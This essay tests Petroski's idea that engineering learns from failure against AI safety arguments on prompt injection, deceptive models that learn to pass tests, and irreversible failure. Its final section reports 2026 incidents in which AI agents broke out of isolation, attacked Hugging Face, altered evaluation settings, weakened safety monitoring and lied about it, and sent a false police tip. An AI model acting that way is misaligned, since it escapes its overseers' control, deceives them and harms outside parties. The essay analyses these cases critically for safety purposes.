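Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and concluded that nobody had knowingly gambled with the lives of the Challenger crew. Each time a shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, engineers had a reason to treat that much damage as acceptable, and they judged the next damage against the new standard. She called this *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed.

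*Challenger* fits the claim that success breeds failure better than any of the bridges, because NASA's records show that it relaxed its standard for acceptable O-ring damage from flight to flight. But the successes were only partial. On one flight, heat had burned an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. By that standard the O-rings had been failing since 1981, and NASA could have learned from those failures before the fatal flight.

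### Three other explanations

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that a lack of knowledge is the main problem. They argue that people knew beforehand of the dangers behind disasters such as *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Bhopal, but that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Another case study would not have helped the Thiokol engineers, who lacked the authority to stop the *Challenger* launch.

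Petroski's best reply is that past success often makes inaction seem reasonable, and one of Kroll and colleagues' own examples supports him. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already proved reliable on a military tanker. The version on the MAX differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing was under commercial pressure, but it made its case by extrapolating from a success. Petroski's reply explains why managers might dismiss a warning, but it doesn't help an engineer who believes the warning and has no power to act on it.

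Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to focusing on failures. If an operation goes wrong once in 10,000 times, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. His alternative, *Safety-II*, is to study how everyday work goes right. According to *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024), it belongs to resilience engineering, a field that treats both successes and failures as results of the normal variation in how people work.

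*Challenger* is good evidence for Hollnagel's view. On the night before the launch, engineers compared the flights with damaged O-rings and saw damage at both 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit, which made temperature look unimportant. They left out the undamaged flights. With those included, all four launches at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Petroski could reply that nobody would have thought to check the temperature of the good flights without the damaged rings. That's fair, but he would have to give up his remark that success stories teach us only that they are successes.

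Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours. By the 3/n rule, testing could show this only after three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that the industry made airliners this safe by changing its designs very slowly. Large fleets flew for decades, some aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and the next model was similar enough for the lesson to apply. Few technologies can do the same. Nuclear reactors, for example, are far fewer than airliners and vary in design, and nobody would tolerate that many accidents.

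Petroski could accept most of this, since it states his first claim along with its conditions and helps explain why extrapolation is dangerous. The Aerospace Corporation similarly finds, from more than 800 American and European missions, that launches become more reliable with experience of the same family of rockets, as engineers find and correct defects.

He might add that some lessons carry over from one design to another. Johnson (2013), in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, describes how rocket and satellite failures in the 1950s and 1960s led to new ways of managing and checking projects, even though most of NASA's missions were one of a kind. But Downer asks for more than improvement. Better checking makes a new spacecraft safer, but it doesn't show that the spacecraft is anywhere near as safe as an airliner.

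### When a failure teaches

A failure improves the next design only if someone survives it with the means to try again, finds out what went wrong, and tells the people working on similar designs. Organisations often fail to find the cause or to share it. People have good reason to keep failures to themselves when they expect to be blamed. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame, they usually said 2 to 5%, but they said 70 to 90% were treated as blameworthy.

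Even organisations that write up their failures don't always act on the lessons. Sillito and Pope examined 13 reports on software failures at companies such as GitHub and Slack, and found that only 29 of the 50 lessons came with a planned action. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre. They found that learning there was informal and inconsistent, that knowledge was lost when staff left, and that the same kinds of failure recurred.

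These conditions also conflict with each other. A catastrophe gets a thorough investigation and wide attention, but it may leave nobody able to try again. Small failures and near misses are much easier to survive but also much easier to ignore.

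## How do AI safety writers use the argument, and does it carry over?

Petroski wrote about artificial intelligence as a tool for designing structures. A 2024 column in the Fountain Hills Times, an Arizona newspaper, quotes him as writing that past successes alone can't guarantee a new design, so AI, expert systems and other design aids "whose logic follows examples of success can only have limited application". The column gives no book or date for the quotation. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were most fashionable in the 1980s, and Petroski made a similar argument in *Design Paradigms* (1994). In a passage in Today in Science History's *Henry Petroski Quotes*, he reasons that a design that stands may be a worse guide to extrapolation than one that falls, because the standing design's true factor of safety remains unknown.

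As a forecast about AI, the remark is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Modern systems also learn from failures, because developers train them partly by trial and error. But Petroski's reason for doubting design aids concerned evidence. It holds however capable AI becomes, and it applies to AI systems as readily as to bridges.

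The newspaper column cites Petroski. The AI safety writers who make similar arguments mostly draw on other sources, such as oil refining, space probes and Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. The resemblance to his argument doesn't show that he influenced them.

### Clean records

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) comments on an essay of the same title by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Both worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email, and the system follows them. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems take consequential actions after reading such text, and that because this usually goes well, they drop human checks on the grounds that "it worked last time". He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence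 of robust security".

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a bridge exposed to storms, because attackers deliberately look for the system's weak points. Suppose an AI assistant reads 300,000 emails without an incident. By the 3/n rule, the risk from each ordinary email is probably below 1 in 100,000. If none of those emails contained an attack, the record gives no upper bound on the risk from attacks. An attacker with a trick that works one time in ten can send it 20 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

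The claim that success makes companies careless is harder to establish. A company might drop human checks because nothing has gone wrong, or because checks are slow and its competitors skip them. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes a headline-grabbing loss.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* adds that developers can produce a misleading record themselves. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction; the essay's author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.) Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Some tests give an AI system what looks like a chance to deceive its developers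 without being caught, and if it takes that chance, the failure is evident. Training the system to pass those tests may make it honest, or may make it better at recognising tests.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of systems are deceptive, and that a test catches 90% of those and passes all the honest ones. A system that passes has about a 2% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose that training against the test makes half the deceptive systems honest and teaches the rest to pass 90% of the time. This is an improvement, because only 10% of systems are now deceptive. But about 9% of the systems that pass are deceptive, so developers now learn almost nothing from a pass.

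Tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that a danger outside a model's assumptions doesn't widen the model's error bars, because it isn't in the calculation. He uses the example of a turkey that grows more confident each morning it is fed and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday. Petroski gave a similar example when he told Faith & Leadership that the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had run for years before the 2011 tsunami, was "a success up until it was a failure".

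The closest parallel to the bridges comes from METR, which independently evaluates AI systems. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

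METR's reasoning resembles Sibly and Walker's account of early bridges. Just as a short column is safe from buckling because it is short, a sufficiently weak model can't cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. AI companies are working hard to remove that weakness. Once they do, the years without a catastrophe will be poor evidence about the stronger models, because the earlier ones were too weak to show what a capable model with bad aims would do. The new behaviour could not be called "unwitting", however, because METR has written down that weakness is what prevents a catastrophe, whereas Sibly and Walker's engineers had forgotten what was keeping their bridges up.

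### Failures that nobody can correct

Petroski's remedy was to study each failure and design again. That doesn't help after an *irreversible failure*, which leaves nobody able to correct the design and try again.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the observation that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for AI, he argues, humanity probably survives, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two familiar ones are a sudden jump in AI's abilities and an AI that behaves well only to deceive its overseers. Wentworth adds some more ordinary ones:

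- **Hidden problems.** An executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages, so they stop the software from reporting errors. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same effect. It fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.
- **Questions nobody asks.** An AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb.
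- **Slow harm.** Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its damage to people took decades to become clear.

Ignorance was only part of the problem in the petrol example. Five workers died making the additive at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and doctors warned against the fuel at the time. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that organisations often know about a danger and don't act. It also weakens Wentworth's first step, since people may fail to fix a problem they can see.

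Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a starker case in *Irretrievability* (May 2026). One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA had designed to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the lander's battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Another example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked and accumulated during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months.

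Yudkowsky argues that AI developers face the same difficulty with far less understanding of what they are building. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must eventually work on systems that could. The experiments are safe because they differ from the real case in the respect that matters most. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The MIRI essay adds that risk assessors normally have decades of records, but nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so n is zero in the 3/n rule.

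Space probes show the problem of getting something right the first time, but their losses weren't fully irreversible. NASA still had its engineers after losing Mars Observer, and three years later it launched Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the lost instruments. The argument about AI needs the further premise that a sufficiently powerful system could stop people from trying again. If an AI with bad aims could only do limited damage, it would be an ordinary engineering failure, and Petroski's remedy of learning from failure would apply.

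The usual reply is that lesser failures will come first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that people can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error before any attempt on which everything depends. AI systems may also try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers something to study. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that people can learn something from early failures, but he doubts that they can learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Petroski's work offers some support to both sides, because he thought failures were the best guide to extrapolation but also found that engineers repeatedly failed when they extrapolated.

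### The case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them based on how they work in use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing weaker systems early gives society time to adapt and reduces the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts this approach with the company's earlier caution over GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld in 2019. The company had since come to see advanced AI as arriving through a series of steps, and it believed it could learn from each step how to make the next one safer.

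Releasing systems in small steps is a sensible way to find problems that show up in use and do limited harm, and it keeps developers from relying entirely on tests designed by people who may have missed something. But small steps don't guarantee small failures. An engineer who lengthened columns step by step and watched only for collapses would have had no warning before one buckled, whereas measuring how easily each column bent sideways would have revealed the danger. What developers monitor between releases therefore matters as much as how small the steps are. Altman also wrote that OpenAI might one day change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted enough. Petroski's argument suggests that a good record would make such a shift harder to recognise.

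Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend gradual correction on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor tasks before trusting an AI system with important ones. By their reasoning, a robot that stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly would never be trusted to run a factory. They point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand.

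Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence shows that early tests can mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. That failure fits Petroski's account well, because the flaw emerged in use, people found the cause, and other developers could learn from it. A system that behaved well to gain trust would be a harder case, because every minor task it completed would add to a misleading record. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with better detection, including by examining a system's internal workings. They may be right, but past success with simpler technologies can't establish that these detection methods will work.

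### Could safety work make failure worse?

If small failures are useful, preventing them might be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. They argue that if AI is similarly certain to fail, and its failures get worse as it grows more powerful, then safety work that postpones the first failure does more harm than good. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

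They consider the objection that people could learn from the first failure, and answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. They also doubt that learning could keep up, because safety depends on fallible people and must be nearly perfect, while a powerful system can do damage without much precision.

The argument has a gap, though, which a little algebra exposes. Let d be the harm from an early failure and D the harm from a later, worse one. Suppose safety work prevents the early failure, and the later one then happens with probability q. Without safety work the early failure happens, and the later one still follows with probability r. Safety work does more harm only if

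qD > d + rD, or q − r > d/D

If d is 10,000 deaths and D is a million, the early disaster has to cut the chance of the later one by more than one percentage point compared with doing safety work. That is a small reduction, and a frightening disaster might achieve it. But if people learn nothing from the early disaster and keep building, r is no lower than q and safety work is the better choice. The climber's case seems so clear because a broken leg ends the climb. Cappelen and colleagues therefore need early failures to change what people do, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about learning. They come close to admitting this when they discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. They say it is right to save the village unless its destruction would help to protect the town.

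They also assume that safety work can't prevent failure altogether, and their threshold of 10,000 deaths leaves out smaller failures that people might learn from first. Much safety work, such as testing and monitoring, is meant to reveal those smaller failures sooner, so the chalk is a poor analogy for it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

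The break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", supports the reply that lesser failures come first, because the agents could do something alarming but could not stop anyone from investigating. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

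OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced written safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

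Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that bad behaviour led to shutdown and redesign, as they had predicted. But they expected organisations to decide how much access a system gets, and nobody had given these agents access to Hugging Face. The failure happened during a test, before the agents had begun the gradual move from minor to important tasks.

Agents had misbehaved before the break-in. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, and Fortune reports that most dated from May or June. According to Information Age, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The problems continued after the first pause. In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News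 reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Damage to monitoring is especially worrying because, like the Viking update, it affects the means of finding and correcting other mistakes.

OpenAI has learned more about containing its agents than about why they misbehave. Containment is worth having because it limits harm, but the Hyatt investigators also found out why the connection broke. Cutting off the internet makes training safer by making it less like the conditions in which people will use the system, so good behaviour in training becomes a weaker guide to behaviour after release.

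Other developers had similar problems. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and Fortune reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations fairly promptly after its own review, but nearly three months after the Hugging Face break-in had shown what agents might do with such access. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the agreement sets no deadlines, and Google and Meta didn't sign.
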